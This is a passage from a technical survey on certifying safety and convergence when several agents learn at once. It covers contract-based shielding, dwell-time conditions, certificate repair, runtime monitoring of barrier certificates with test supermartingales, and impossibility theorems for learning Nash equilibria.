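where c combines the Lipschitz constants of L and of the dynamics. The amount by which L used to fall acts as a budget for changing the action. Suppose that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the old policy is u = −0.2x, and L = |x|. L falls by 0.2|x| per step and c is 1, so the new action may differ from the old one by 0.2|x|. The test therefore accepts u = −kx for any k from 0 to 0.4, although the system converges for any k between 0 and 2. With several agents, the budget applies to their joint action, so they have to agree on how to share it.

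### Promises that hold during training

Safety can also depend on commitments about agents' behaviour rather than their parameters. In shielding, a program called a shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, and the agent learns from the actions that remain. Multiple agents need a way to coordinate their shields. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint choice (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent has to be safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0, even if (1, 0) would give the team a higher reward.

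*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with contracts. A contract contains one promise for each agent, and together the promises must imply the group's safety requirement. For example, if the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1. The promises can depend on one another, so a program has to check them all at once.

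The program works with a finite list of states, each of which records the state of the world and the status of every promise. It deletes any state in which a promise is already broken. It also deletes any state where it cannot give each agent its own list of permitted actions such that every combination of those actions leads to a remaining state. It repeats this until there are no more states to delete. If the starting state remains, the program certifies the contract and gives each agent its list of permitted actions for every remaining state.

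The surviving states form a forward-invariant set for every combination of permitted actions. Agents can therefore change their policies at any time during training without endangering the group, as long as they choose only actions on their lists. This guarantee holds from the first step of training, whereas an agent has to incur a penalty for unsafe behaviour before it can learn from it.

One of the test environments has two agents that hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through. The runner must always be able to get back until one of the agents reaches the goal. Without promises, the runner has to stay out of the doorways, because a holder might step off its plate. If each holder promises to stay put until the goal is reached, the runner can go through. In three of the six environments, no set of ordinary, separate shields could enforce the chosen safety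 requirement. Where ordinary shields worked, contracts increased the reward and brought it close to that of a centrally controlled team.

During training, a second learning program chooses among certified contracts based on the team's recent reward. It changes contracts only when an episode ends and the world resets. This avoids switching mid-episode, when the agents may be in a state that is safe under the old contract but not under the new one.

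The method needs a finite model that represents the safety-relevant behaviour exactly, and each agent must be able to work out its own list from what it observes. The search for contracts can also be long. In the largest environments, Adalat and colleagues considered up to 12,001 contracts and certified up to 390. For robots with continuous positions and speeds, the number of states in a fine enough grid would again grow exponentially with the number of agents.

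### Slow updates

If no common certificate exists, the agents can wait between updates. Suppose that each set of policies has its own Lyapunov function, which falls at a rate of at least λ while those policies are in force. Suppose also that, at any given state, no two of these functions differ by more than a factor of μ. If the agents keep each set of policies for a time τ, the current function shrinks by a factor of e^(−λτ) between switches and rises by at most a factor of μ at each switch. The rise and fall together amount to a decrease if μe^(−λτ) < 1, which means

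τ > ln μ / λ.

The waiting time τ is called the dwell time. For A and B, the coefficients 0.1 and 3 differ by a factor of 30, so μ = 30. W is quadratic in the prices, so it decays at twice their rate, 2(1 − √0.3), or about 0.905. The required dwell time is therefore ln 30 / 0.905, or about 3.8 units of time. The exact solution shows that regular alternation is stable for dwell times beyond about 2.1, so the condition requires nearly twice as long as necessary in that case. However, the condition also covers irregular switching and can be checked without solving the equations.

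Smaller updates each need a shorter wait, but they do not reduce the total time. Suppose the programs move from A to B in 100 steps, each dividing k₁ by 1.035 and multiplying k₂ by the same number, so that k₁k₂ stays at 0.3. Now μ is only about 1.035, and the dwell time is about 0.038, but the 100 waits again add up to 3.8 units of time. The condition in effect limits how fast the agents can learn.

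It also requires every intermediate pair to be stable, so the order of updates matters. If the second program raises k₂ to 3 before the first has lowered k₁, the programs pass through (3, 3), where prices grow more than sevenfold per unit of time. If the first program updates first, they pass through (0.1, 0.1), which is stable. Programs that update independently cannot ensure the safe order.

In a large group, the waiting times also add up. If 3.8 units of time must pass between updates, ten agents that take turns can each update only once every 38 units. They could all update at the same moment, but then someone would have to certify the new policies together.

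Tanwani (2022), in *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions*, traces dwell time to Morse in 1996 and a looser version, average dwell time, to Hespanha and Morse in 1999. Average dwell time allows at most N₀ + T/τ switches in any period of length T, so agents can make several quick updates if they pause for long enough afterwards. The same limit on τ still ensures convergence, but the short-term guarantee is weaker. With μ = 30 and N₀ = 3, the bound on the Lyapunov function is 30³ = 27,000 times its starting value, multiplied by a factor that shrinks over time. A real system might leave its safe operating range long before that factor has shrunk much.

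### The other agents as a bounded disturbance

An agent can also ignore how the others learn and prepare for the worst they could do. This treats their influence as the disturbance described earlier. If, in each step, that influence can raise V by at most ν and V otherwise falls by a fraction κ, the state stays in the set V ≤ ρ whenever ν/κ ≤ ρ.

Suppose the first agent's state follows

x₁(next) = 0.8x₁ + 0.1x₂,

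and the second agent keeps |x₂| at or below 2. With V = |x₁|, κ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so ν/κ = 1. If |x₁| starts at or below 1, it stays there. The second agent can retrain every second, behave randomly or try to do harm, and the bound still holds.

This approach proves less than the previous ones. For example, if the second agent holds x₂ at 2, x₁ settles at 1 instead of returning to 0. The approach also leads to more cautious behaviour, as with the two robots in the corridor.

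The argument also requires a guaranteed bound on x₂. Suppose the second agent follows x₂(next) = 0.8x₂ + c·x₁, where c is the policy parameter it learns. While |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| cannot rise above 2 if |c| is at most 0.4, because 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2. The two bounds at each step then guarantee both bounds at the next, however often the second agent changes c within this limit. At c = 0.5, the argument fails because |x₂| can reach 2.1. The guarantee therefore depends again on a small-gain condition and a limit on parameters, although this limit is much less restrictive than requiring the agents to stop learning.

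For safety, a bound on the disturbance must hold at all times, as Wei and colleagues point out in their work on agents that disconnect from a network. An earlier protocol ensured that the agents' estimation errors would return to a permitted range, but it let them leave that range temporarily, and a collision or a blackout can happen during that time. Similarly, a guarantee that a neighbour's training will eventually produce acceptable behaviour does not ensure safety during the training.

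A fixed bound has to cover the worst case from the start, which can make an agent needlessly cautious. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the bound during operation. Its robot controller uses a neural network to learn the current disturbance, such as wind or an unexpected payload on a drone. It then applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a range for the next one. The controller keeps a larger safety margin when the range is wide and can reduce the margin as data accumulate. The guarantee holds with a stated probability and assumes that the dynamics and the trajectory change smoothly. Wind often approximately meets that assumption, but a neighbouring agent that switches to a new policy all at once may not.

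*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the worst-case idea to shields. The shield uses a range of transition probabilities instead of a single set, and requires a minimum probability of safety under the worst case in that range. It permits exactly the policies that meet this requirement. If the true probabilities are unknown, the agent can estimate the range from samples, and the range narrows as samples accumulate. But samples collected before a neighbour's update describe its old policy, so a narrow range may be wrong after the update. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes barrier functions for several agents with coupled constraints as an open problem and lists non-stationary learning as one of the difficulties.

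### Verifying again after each update

The agents can instead submit each proposed set of policies to a verifier and adopt it only if the proof succeeds. Li and colleagues describe three possible answers: "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". After either of the last two, the agents keep their old policies. This doesn't restrict how they learn, but they cannot use a new policy until the verifier has finished.

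How much verification slows learning depends on how long it takes compared with the time between policy updates. Suppose that agents propose new policies once a minute. Zhou and colleagues verified their platoons in 41 to 47 seconds by having one agent represent each group of equivalent agents, which would be fast enough to keep up. Verifying the drone formations took about 13 minutes, so the agents could adopt at most about one proposal in 13. Agents that learn separately are also no longer all equivalent, so this shortcut might not be available.

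A proof for the new policies still applies only while those policies are fixed, so the change from old to new needs a separate check. For safety, it is enough that the new barrier function is at or below zero at the current state. The system then stays safe for as long as the new policies remain in force. If every change passes this check, the system stays safe indefinitely, with no minimum time between changes.

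The pricing programs could use the same idea to keep their prices bounded. They choose a level c and switch from A to B only when W_B is at most c, and from B to A only when W_A is at most c. While A is in force, W_A stays at or below c and shrinks, and W_B is never more than 30 times W_A. The programs therefore wait at most 3.8 units of time before they can switch, and less for some prices. To make the prices converge as well, they would have to lower c from one switch to the next.

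Local certificates reduce the work of re-verification after a policy change. In a group with one Lyapunov function per agent, an agent that changes its policy but keeps its function Vᵢ affects only its own inequality. The verifier rechecks that inequality and the sum of the agent's gains, and the rest of the joint proof still holds. If the agent needs a new Vᵢ, the verifier also has to recheck the neighbours' inequalities, which contain Vᵢ.

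### Repairing a certificate

When a certificate fails after a change, repairing it may be faster than training a new one. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a controlled system that meets a new, permanent obstacle. They draw a box around the obstacle, keep the old policy and barrier function outside it, and look for new ones inside.

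The program tries the smallest change first, adjusting only the last layer of the barrier network and keeping the policy fixed. The barrier conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so finding suitable weights is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The conditions are imposed at grid points, with a margin large enough to cover the states in between. If no weights work, the program adjusts the policy too, and if that fails, it retrains the policy and the whole barrier network inside the box.

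The program then checks the border of the box. When the system crosses it, the barrier value just after must be at most a fixed fraction of the value just before, as after an ordinary step. This condition joins the two certificates into one, which was not possible with W_A and W_B for the pricing programs.

The table gives times in seconds for three of the four test systems. "Failed" means that retraining produced no certificate within two hours.

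| System | New obstacle | Repair | Verification | Total | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | first | 65.9 | 2.0 | 67.9 | 1,516 |
| B1 | second | 10.3 | 3.2 | 13.5 | failed |
| Mountain car | first | 304.9 | 16.7 | 321.6 | 1,114 |
| Mountain car | second | 12.2 | 16.7 | 28.9 | failed |
| Pendulum | first | 891.5 | 40.8 | 932.3 | failed |
| Pendulum | second | 14.8 | 68.1 | 82.9 | failed |

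The second repair is much faster because it starts from the first. After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned on average about 16% less reward than the originals had earned without obstacles. Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield that intervenes whenever the system approaches an obstacle. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, the shield used 573 seconds of computation and the repairs used 96.

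A certificate is easier to repair after a new obstacle appears than after a neighbouring agent changes its policy. The obstacle makes some states unsafe but does not change how the system moves, so the old certificate remains valid outside the obstacle's box. A neighbour's update can change the dynamics wherever the two agents interact. If they interact nearly everywhere, there is almost no unaffected region where the old certificate still holds. There is also less time for the repair. An 83-second repair is useful for an obstacle that stays for a month, but if a neighbour updates its policy every minute, the repair would be obsolete before it finished.

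### Monitoring a certificate during use

The approaches so far require a model of the system or a trusted limit on the other agents' behaviour. Without either, nobody can prove that a certificate still holds, but a program can look for evidence that it has failed. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) presents such a monitor for deterministic systems with unknown dynamics. After each observation, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions at the current state and estimates the certificate function's rate of change from two successive observations.

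Monitoring the Lyapunov function can reveal a problem before any harm occurs, because a rise is visible immediately, whereas no finite period of observation can show that a system will never converge. A second monitor, for safety only, estimates the time until a violation and warns if it is short. The flagged states become training data for a new policy and certificate, and the process repeats until the monitor finds no more violations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee that the repaired certificate is correct.

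A stochastic barrier function B has to meet its condition only on average, so a single rise in B does not show that the certificate has failed. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a statistical test to check whether the condition holds. The null hypothesis is that, at every step, the expected next value of B is no higher than its present value.

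The test works like a gambler who suspects that the certificate is wrong and bets that B will rise. The gambler starts with a capital of 1, and each step multiplies the capital by the betting factor

1 + b·(B(next state) − B(present state)).

The gambler chooses the bet size b before seeing the next state, with 0 ≤ b ≤ 1/B(present state). The upper limit keeps the capital from going negative even if B drops to zero. Under the null hypothesis, the expected change in B is zero or negative, so the expected betting factor is at most 1 and the capital is a nonnegative supermartingale, known as a test supermartingale.

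The monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. If the certificate is valid, the probability of an alarm at any point in the run is at most α, by Ville's inequality. The monitor can check after every step without weakening this guarantee, and it needs no model of the system.

The guarantee holds for any permitted betting strategy, but the strategy determines how quickly the monitor detects a bad certificate. The simplest strategy is to bet the maximum every time. The capital then equals the current value of B divided by its starting value, so a run that starts at B = 0.1 triggers an alarm only when B reaches 2. Under the adaptive strategy of Cao, Wu and colleagues, the gambler bets more when B has recently been rising steadily and nothing when it has been falling. Suppose B repeatedly climbs from 0.1 to 0.2 and drops back. At best, the gambler doubles the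 capital on every climb and loses nothing on the falls, so five climbs would be enough for an alarm. With a valid certificate, the gambler cannot expect to profit this way, because the falls are too unpredictable to avoid.

### How well the monitor works

For each test system, Cao, Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 starting states and simulated 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each, with α = 5%. One of the valid certificates, B(x) = x², can be checked by hand. In its system, the state x is multiplied at each step by (0.5 + 1.5ξ)(1 − x²), where ξ is random and uniform between −1 and 1. The average of (0.5 + 1.5ξ)² is 1, so the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which is less than x² whenever 0 < |x| < 1.

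The other valid certificate belongs to an oscillator with two state variables. To make the certificate fail during a run, they added noise from step 100 that pushed one variable upwards by up to 0.0045 per step. A third system had a neural certificate that was wrong from the start. The table shows the results with a constant alarm threshold of 20.

| Certificate | Betting strategy | Starting states with alarms in more than 5% of runs | Highest alarm rate from any starting state |
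|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one variable | adaptive | 0% | 0.9% |
| Valid, one variable | maximum | 0% | 4.8% |
| Valid, oscillator | either | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator, noise from step 100 | adaptive | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| Oscillator, noise from step 100 | maximum | 18.1% | 100% |
| Wrong from the start | adaptive | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wrong from the start | maximum | 24.0% | 69.4% |

False alarms stayed below 5% everywhere, as the theory requires. The maximum bet always detected the noise from some starting states, where B was tiny, but missed it from most others. The adaptive strategy detected it from a much wider range of states.

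The threshold can also vary during a run. In the default version, it starts at about 1,090 and falls to 20 by the last step, so a brief fluctuation early on is less likely to cause an alarm. This lowered the highest false-alarm rate of the adaptive strategy from 0.9% to 0.1%, but it also lowered the highest detection rate for the noisy oscillator from 92.0% to 81.5%. A threshold that starts below 20 and rises detects problems sooner, but it raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 5% to 13.6%.

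The robot trial used a simulated arm controlled by π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. Cao, Wu and colleagues introduced six kinds of fault, such as rotating the movement commands by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the hand left a permitted box. They set α to 10% and used a rising threshold, which guarantees a false alarm rate of at most about 27%.

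The monitor raised an alarm in 137 of the 180 faulty runs and in none of the runs without a fault. Without intervention, the hand left the box in 83 of the faulty runs. When an alarm stopped the arm, this number fell to 19, and the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. After the policy's movements were corrected using the recorded runs, the arm completed 101 tasks and its hand left the box once. Each monitoring step took less than half a millisecond.

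### What an alarm means

An alarm is evidence against the certificate, but it does not predict that the system will enter the unsafe set. For the noisy oscillator, the certificate failed and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of its million runs at the default threshold, but none of them left the safe set.

A missed or late alarm is more dangerous than a false one. In some of the robot runs, the hand left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. In the system whose certificate was wrong from the start, 43% of runs became unsafe without intervention, and stopping at the alarm reduced this only to 23%. The theory limits false alarms but not missed ones, so a run without an alarm does not show that the certificate is valid.

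The limit on false alarms applies to each episode separately. Over 100 episodes with a valid certificate, a 5% limit allows up to five false alarms on average. To keep the probability of any false alarm over those episodes below 5%, the monitor could use α = 0.05% in each episode, but this would raise the threshold from 20 to 2,000 and slow detection.

The monitored policy and the barrier function B stay fixed within an episode, and any retraining takes place between episodes. The rest of the world can change during an episode, as it did when the noise began at step 100. The null hypothesis is only that B is not expected to rise, given everything that has happened so far. If other agents update during an episode without breaking that condition, the limit on false alarms still holds. If their updates do break it, the monitor may detect the effect without any information about how they learn,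 although an alarm does not identify which agent caused it.

Retraining after an alarm is harder in a group than in these experiments, where only one system was retrained. If two agents both retrain after alarms, each collects data about the other's old policy, and each new policy can invalidate the certificate that the other has just repaired. The learning dynamics determine whether these repairs ever end.

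## When the learning process itself has a Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function whose state is the agents' strategies can also prove that the learning dynamics converge. If the policies provably converge, a certificate that holds with some margin for the final policies eventually stops needing repair.

### Games and learning rules

A game gives each player a set of strategies and a payoff that depends on everyone's choice. A strategy can be a number, such as a price, or a mixed strategy, which gives the probability that the player picks each of its actions. The players are at a Nash equilibrium if none of them can gain by changing only its own strategy.

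In gradient learning, each player moves its strategy in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest. In replicator dynamics, a player raises the probability xᵢ of an action according to how far the action's payoff exceeds the player's average payoff:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(payoff of action i − average payoff).

Both rules are uncoupled, a term from Hart and Mas-Colell's *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003). In uncoupled dynamics, a player's adjustment may depend on its own payoffs and on the other players' actions, but not on their payoffs. This restriction is natural because competitors' actions are much easier to observe than their payoffs.

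The equations of the two pricing programs can also describe learning. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are now the strategies of two players with payoffs

u₁ = −x₁²/2 + k₁x₁x₂ and u₂ = −x₂²/2 + k₂x₁x₂.

Gradient learning then gives those equations, but k₁ and k₂ are now fixed by the payoffs, and the players learn x₁ and x₂. For positive k₁ and k₂, learning therefore converges to the Nash equilibrium at (0, 0) exactly when k₁k₂ < 1.

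### Potential games

In a potential game, whenever one player changes its strategy, its payoff changes by exactly as much as a function P that is the same for all players. Under gradient learning, dP/dt is the sum of the squares of the players' gradients, so P rises until every player's gradient is zero. The Lyapunov function is the highest value of P minus its current value.

Suppose that four drivers choose between two roads, and the delay on each road in minutes equals the number of cars on it. To compute the potential, add up 1 + 2 + … + n for each road with n cars, then sum over both roads. Because drivers want less delay, the potential falls when a driver gains by switching. If all four start on the same road, the potential is 10. The first driver to leave cuts their delay from 4 minutes to 1, and the potential falls by the same 3, to 7. The next driver to leave cuts their delay from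 3 minutes to 2, and the potential falls by 1, to 6. With two cars on each road, nobody can gain by moving.

The players don't need to know the potential, or even that one exists. In *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms*, Bournez and Cohen (2018) study a rule in which every player picks an action at random from its mixed strategy and observes only its own cost. One randomly chosen player then shifts probability towards the action it just tried, shifting more if the cost was low. They prove that the expected potential is a supermartingale under this rule. They use this to bound the expected convergence time, and the bound doubles if the step size is halved.

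A potential exists only if the payoffs satisfy a strict symmetry. In the pricing game, this requires k₁ = k₂ = k, and then P = −x₁²/2 − x₂²/2 + kx₁x₂. Learning can still diverge when a potential exists. With k = 1.2, P has no maximum, so learning raises it forever while the prices diverge. If strategies are bounded, P has a maximum, but there may be several equilibria. The four drivers can split two and two in six ways, and the potential doesn't determine which split they reach.

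### Strongly monotone games

Let g(x) be the list of the players' gradients, so that gradient learning is dx/dt = g(x). A game is strongly monotone if, for some α > 0 and every two lists of strategies x and y,

(g(x) − g(y))·(x − y) ≤ −α|x − y|².

*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) uses this condition with the sign of g reversed. The condition makes gradient learning contracting, meaning that the squared distance between any two runs shrinks at a rate of at least 2α. If y is the equilibrium, the squared distance from x to y is a Lyapunov function.

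For this to hold, each player's payoff must curve downwards in its own strategy strongly enough to outweigh the influence of the others. In the pricing game, α is 1 − (k₁ + k₂)/2, so the game is strongly monotone exactly when k₁ + k₂ < 2. The plain sum of squares certified the pricing programs under the same condition, which again excludes some stable pairs, such as (0.8, 1.22).

### Exploration in network games

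If a player has finitely many actions, its expected payoff is linear in its own mixed strategy, so the payoff has no curvature to stabilise learning. Exploration can add curvature. In Q-learning, a player keeps a running score for each action and picks actions with probabilities proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the exploration rate. In a continuous-time approximation, this has the same effect as adding T times the entropy of the player's own strategy to its payoff. Entropy measures how evenly the player spreads its choices, and it curves downwards everywhere.

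Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, calculate how much exploration is enough when each player interacts only with its neighbours in a network. Learning converges to a single outcome if every player's T exceeds

½ × σ × (the largest number of neighbours that any player has).

The number σ measures how much the interests of linked players coincide, and it is zero if one player's gain is always the other's loss. When every link carries the same game, a weaker condition is enough, which uses the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix instead of the number of neighbours.

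For example, suppose the two players on a link each have two actions, and each earns 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Then σ = 2, and the weaker condition gives these thresholds.

| Network | T must exceed, 5 players | T must exceed, 101 players |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, two neighbours each | 2 | 2 |
| Star, all linked to one hub | 2 | 10 |
| Every player linked to every other | 4 | 100 |

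When players interact in a ring, adding more of them doesn't increase the exploration needed to keep learning stable. Earlier work suggested that learning becomes less stable as the number of players grows, but it assumed that every player interacts with every other player.

The Lyapunov function here is the relative entropy, the sum of x̄ᵢ ln(x̄ᵢ/xᵢ) over all players and actions, where x̄ is the final outcome. It is zero when x = x̄ and positive otherwise, and it falls whenever the game with the entropy term is strongly monotone.

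This stability can halve the players' payoffs. When T is above 2, the players in the ring all end up choosing each action half the time, so each earns an average of 1 per round instead of the 2 it could earn if all agreed. A direct calculation shows that this outcome is stable whenever T is above 1, so the condition requires twice the exploration needed for stability. When T is below 1, the players can learn to choose the same action.

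The final outcome is only an approximate Nash equilibrium, because exploring players sometimes choose inferior actions. For example, a player with T = 0.5 who picks the better of two actions 90% of the time loses an average payoff of about 0.11 per round. Hussain and colleagues use a bound on this loss in a central scheme that lowers the exploration rates as far as stability allows.

### Zero-sum games and the size of a step

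If σ is zero, any positive amount of exploration stabilises learning in continuous time. With no exploration, learning can go round in circles. Suppose that one player chooses x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. Gradient learning gives

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x.

The squared distance from the equilibrium, V = x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. The equilibrium is stable, but the players do not converge to it.

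Real learning algorithms take discrete steps. With step size γ, the new strategies are x − γy and y + γx, and the new value of V is

(x − γy)² + (y + γx)² = (1 + γ²)(x² + y²).

V now grows at every step, whatever the step size. With γ = 0.1 it grows by 1% a step and doubles in about 70 steps. With γ = 0.01 doubling takes about 6,900 steps, so a smaller step only delays the divergence. If the players instead take turns, with the second responding to the first's new strategy, x² + y² − γxy stays constant and the strategies keep circling without diverging.

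Now add damping, a pull of strength μ towards zero, so that dx/dt = −y − μx and dy/dt = x − μy. In continuous time, V shrinks at the rate 2μ for any positive μ. In discrete time, each step multiplies V by

(1 − γμ)² + γ² = 1 − 2μγ + (1 + μ²)γ².

This is below 1 exactly when γ < 2μ/(1 + μ²). With μ = 0.1 the limit is about 0.198.

| Step size γ, with μ = 0.1 | Change in V per step |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.7% |
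| 0.1 | −1.0% |
| 0.198 | about 0 |
| 0.3 | +3.1% |
| 0.5 | +15% |

So the function x² + y² certifies one learning algorithm and fails for another that differs only in its step size. The same happens in any strongly monotone game. If L is a Lipschitz constant of g, the calculation above guarantees convergence for γ < 2α/L². In this example, α = μ and L² = 1 + μ², and the bound is exact. A proof for the continuous-time equations therefore doesn't cover the program the agents run until someone has also checked the step size.

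Outside these favourable classes, learning can be chaotic, even with only two players. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) review results showing this for replicator dynamics, and numerical studies in which chaos is typical. They also point out that the players' average behaviour over time can converge even when the behaviour itself is chaotic.

### Learners who do not know they have opponents

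*Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies firms that share a market where the price adjusts gradually to total output. Each firm sees only the price and its own output, and treats its competitors as noise. It fits a model in which it is the only firm, computes the best policy for that model, and adds some random variation so that it can keep learning. The dynamics are coupled because the price and the policies change together.

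The firms' fitted models are wrong, but their errors are useful because they absorb the effect of the other firms' current policies. Each firm therefore computes, in effect, a noisy best response to what the others did in the previous learning period. Chu and colleagues prove that the policies converge to the Nash equilibrium of fully informed firms if each round of best responses multiplies the firms' distance from it by a factor ζ < 1. In their numerical experiments, the policies may oscillate persistently when the equilibrium is not globally stable.

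A simplified version of this market shows what causes the oscillation. Suppose the price instantly adjusts to a minus total output, and a firm that produces q earns (price − c − q/2)q. Its best response is to produce (a − c − R)/3, where R is the other firms' total output. If all N firms produce 1 unit more than their equilibrium output, each will next produce (N − 1)/3 units less than it.

With three firms, an error of 9 units becomes −6, then 4, and keeps shrinking toward zero. The largest deviation of any firm from equilibrium is a Lyapunov function, by the same small-gain argument as for lines of vehicles. With four firms, the error changes sign every period without shrinking. With five, it grows until the firms alternate between producing nothing and producing (a − c)/3 each. The error changes sign because every firm responds perfectly to last period's market, so all of them make the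 same correction at once.

Convergence can also be very slow. The firms make each learning period λ times longer than the last to average out the noise. After n periods, the error has shrunk by a factor of ζⁿ, but the elapsed time has grown roughly as λⁿ. If λ = 2 and ζ = 0.9, each tenfold reduction in the error multiplies the elapsed time by almost four million.

### What uncoupled learners cannot do

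Some classes of games are favourable, but Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled learning rule of a certain kind converges in every game. They consider smooth rules whose state consists only of the strategies, and they require nearby strategies to converge exponentially fast to the equilibrium. They construct games with a single Nash equilibrium and show that no uncoupled rule of this kind converges in all the games close to one of them.

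One proof uses three players who each choose between two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. At the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability ½. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, the equilibrium moves to (y, ½, ½) for some y near ½, because player 1's mix has to keep player 3 indifferent.

Player 1 cannot see this change. An uncoupled rule must keep player 1 still at (y, ½, ½) in the changed game, so it must do the same in the original game. Player 1's adjustment therefore doesn't respond to small changes in its own strategy. The same is true of the other two players, so the matrix that describes learning near the equilibrium has only zeros on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of a matrix have the same sum as its diagonal entries, which is zero here, so they cannot all have negative real parts, and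 the equilibrium is not exponentially stable.

Memory removes part of this obstacle. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, allow each player to keep extra variables, such as a running average of its past payoffs. In the zero-sum game above, let a and b be running averages of y and x, with da/dt = y − a and db/dt = x − b. The players respond to extrapolated strategies instead of current ones:

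dx/dt = −(2y − a), dy/dt = 2x − b.

Neither player uses the other's payoffs, but all four eigenvalues now have real part −½, so the strategies spiral into the equilibrium. A Lyapunov function for this system must depend on all four variables, because each player's memory is part of the state.

Toonsi and Shamma prove that suitable rules of this kind exist for every finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all its actions, provided the equilibrium meets a regularity condition that holds in almost all games. Under these rules, strategies that start close enough to the equilibrium converge to it exponentially fast, and they still do so if the payoffs change slightly.

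However, the right rule depends on the game. Toonsi and Shamma describe pairs of four-player games in which the players have the same payoff tables but different opponents. In one game of each pair, the players respond to each other in a cycle, and in the other they form two pairs. Switching between the games swaps an odd number of columns in the matrix that describes learning near the equilibrium, which reverses the sign of its determinant. The determinant of a stable matrix of a given size always has the same sign, so no rule is exponentially stable in both games.

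For some equilibria, some of the rules also require the players' extra variables to be unstable on their own. A player using such a rule may fail to find its best response even when the other players' strategies are fixed, which makes the rule an implausible choice for an agent that has to do well in ordinary conditions.

Randomness is another way around the theorem. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that uncoupled players who experiment at random can find an equilibrium if they also have some memory. When a pure-strategy equilibrium exists, remembering the last two rounds is enough.

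### A game that defeats every continuous rule

A stronger theorem doesn't require the players to be uncoupled. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, consider any deterministic rule that changes strategies continuously and never moves players away from a Nash equilibrium. They define convergence by means of a Lyapunov function V, which must

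- fall along every trajectory at every point that is not a Nash equilibrium, and
- have the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other.

They prove that some two-player game with three actions each has no such rule and function, in either continuous or discrete time.

The Nash equilibria of this game form a closed ring in a four-dimensional space of strategies. If V existed, the rule would eventually carry every starting point into a thin tube around the ring. The whole space has no holes, so the ring can be shrunk to a point within it, sweeping out a surface. Applying the rule for long enough would move this surface into the tube while leaving its edge, the ring, in place. The ring could then be shrunk to a point without leaving the tube, which is impossible, just as a rubber band running all the way around a ring-shaped tunnel cannot shrink to a point without leaving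 the tunnel.

The second condition on V limits what the theorem rules out. Suppose every point inside a disc moves straight up and slows to a halt at the edge, where points stand still. Every trajectory then converges to an edge point. But each trajectory also starts near a different edge point, so a V with the same value all round the edge cannot decrease along the whole trajectory. Trajectories can therefore converge without such a V, so the theorem doesn't rule out that every trajectory converges to some Nash equilibrium.

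The game is also degenerate, meaning its ring of equilibria depends on exact coincidences between payoffs. For any nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that does converge. It moves the players straight toward one chosen equilibrium, slowing down wherever they have little to gain, and the squared distance to that equilibrium is the Lyapunov function. The rule is trivial, but using it requires finding an equilibrium first.

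For approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies, the impossibility extends to a set of games with positive measure, so it no longer depends on coincidences. In the 2022 version of the work, the result holds for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. But this theorem requires the learning rule to leave every approximate equilibrium unchanged, which is a stronger demand than for exact equilibria alone. Neither theorem covers random rules. Players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, though it may take exponentially long.

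### The cost of computing one step

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, separate three definitions of convergence that are easy to confuse.

| Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Nash convergence | every trajectory has a limit, and the limit is a Nash equilibrium |
| Uniform Nash convergence | the same, with a Lyapunov function that falls at every point that is not a Nash equilibrium |
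| Global Nash convergence | the same again, with equilibria that stand still and a function that is constant on each connected set of equilibria |

The 2023 theorem rules out only global convergence. Learning rules that meet the first two definitions exist for every game, since players can always move toward a fixed equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues ask whether any such rule is practical. They call a rule locally tractable if a computer can calculate each step in time polynomial in the size of the game, even if the rule needs exponentially many steps.

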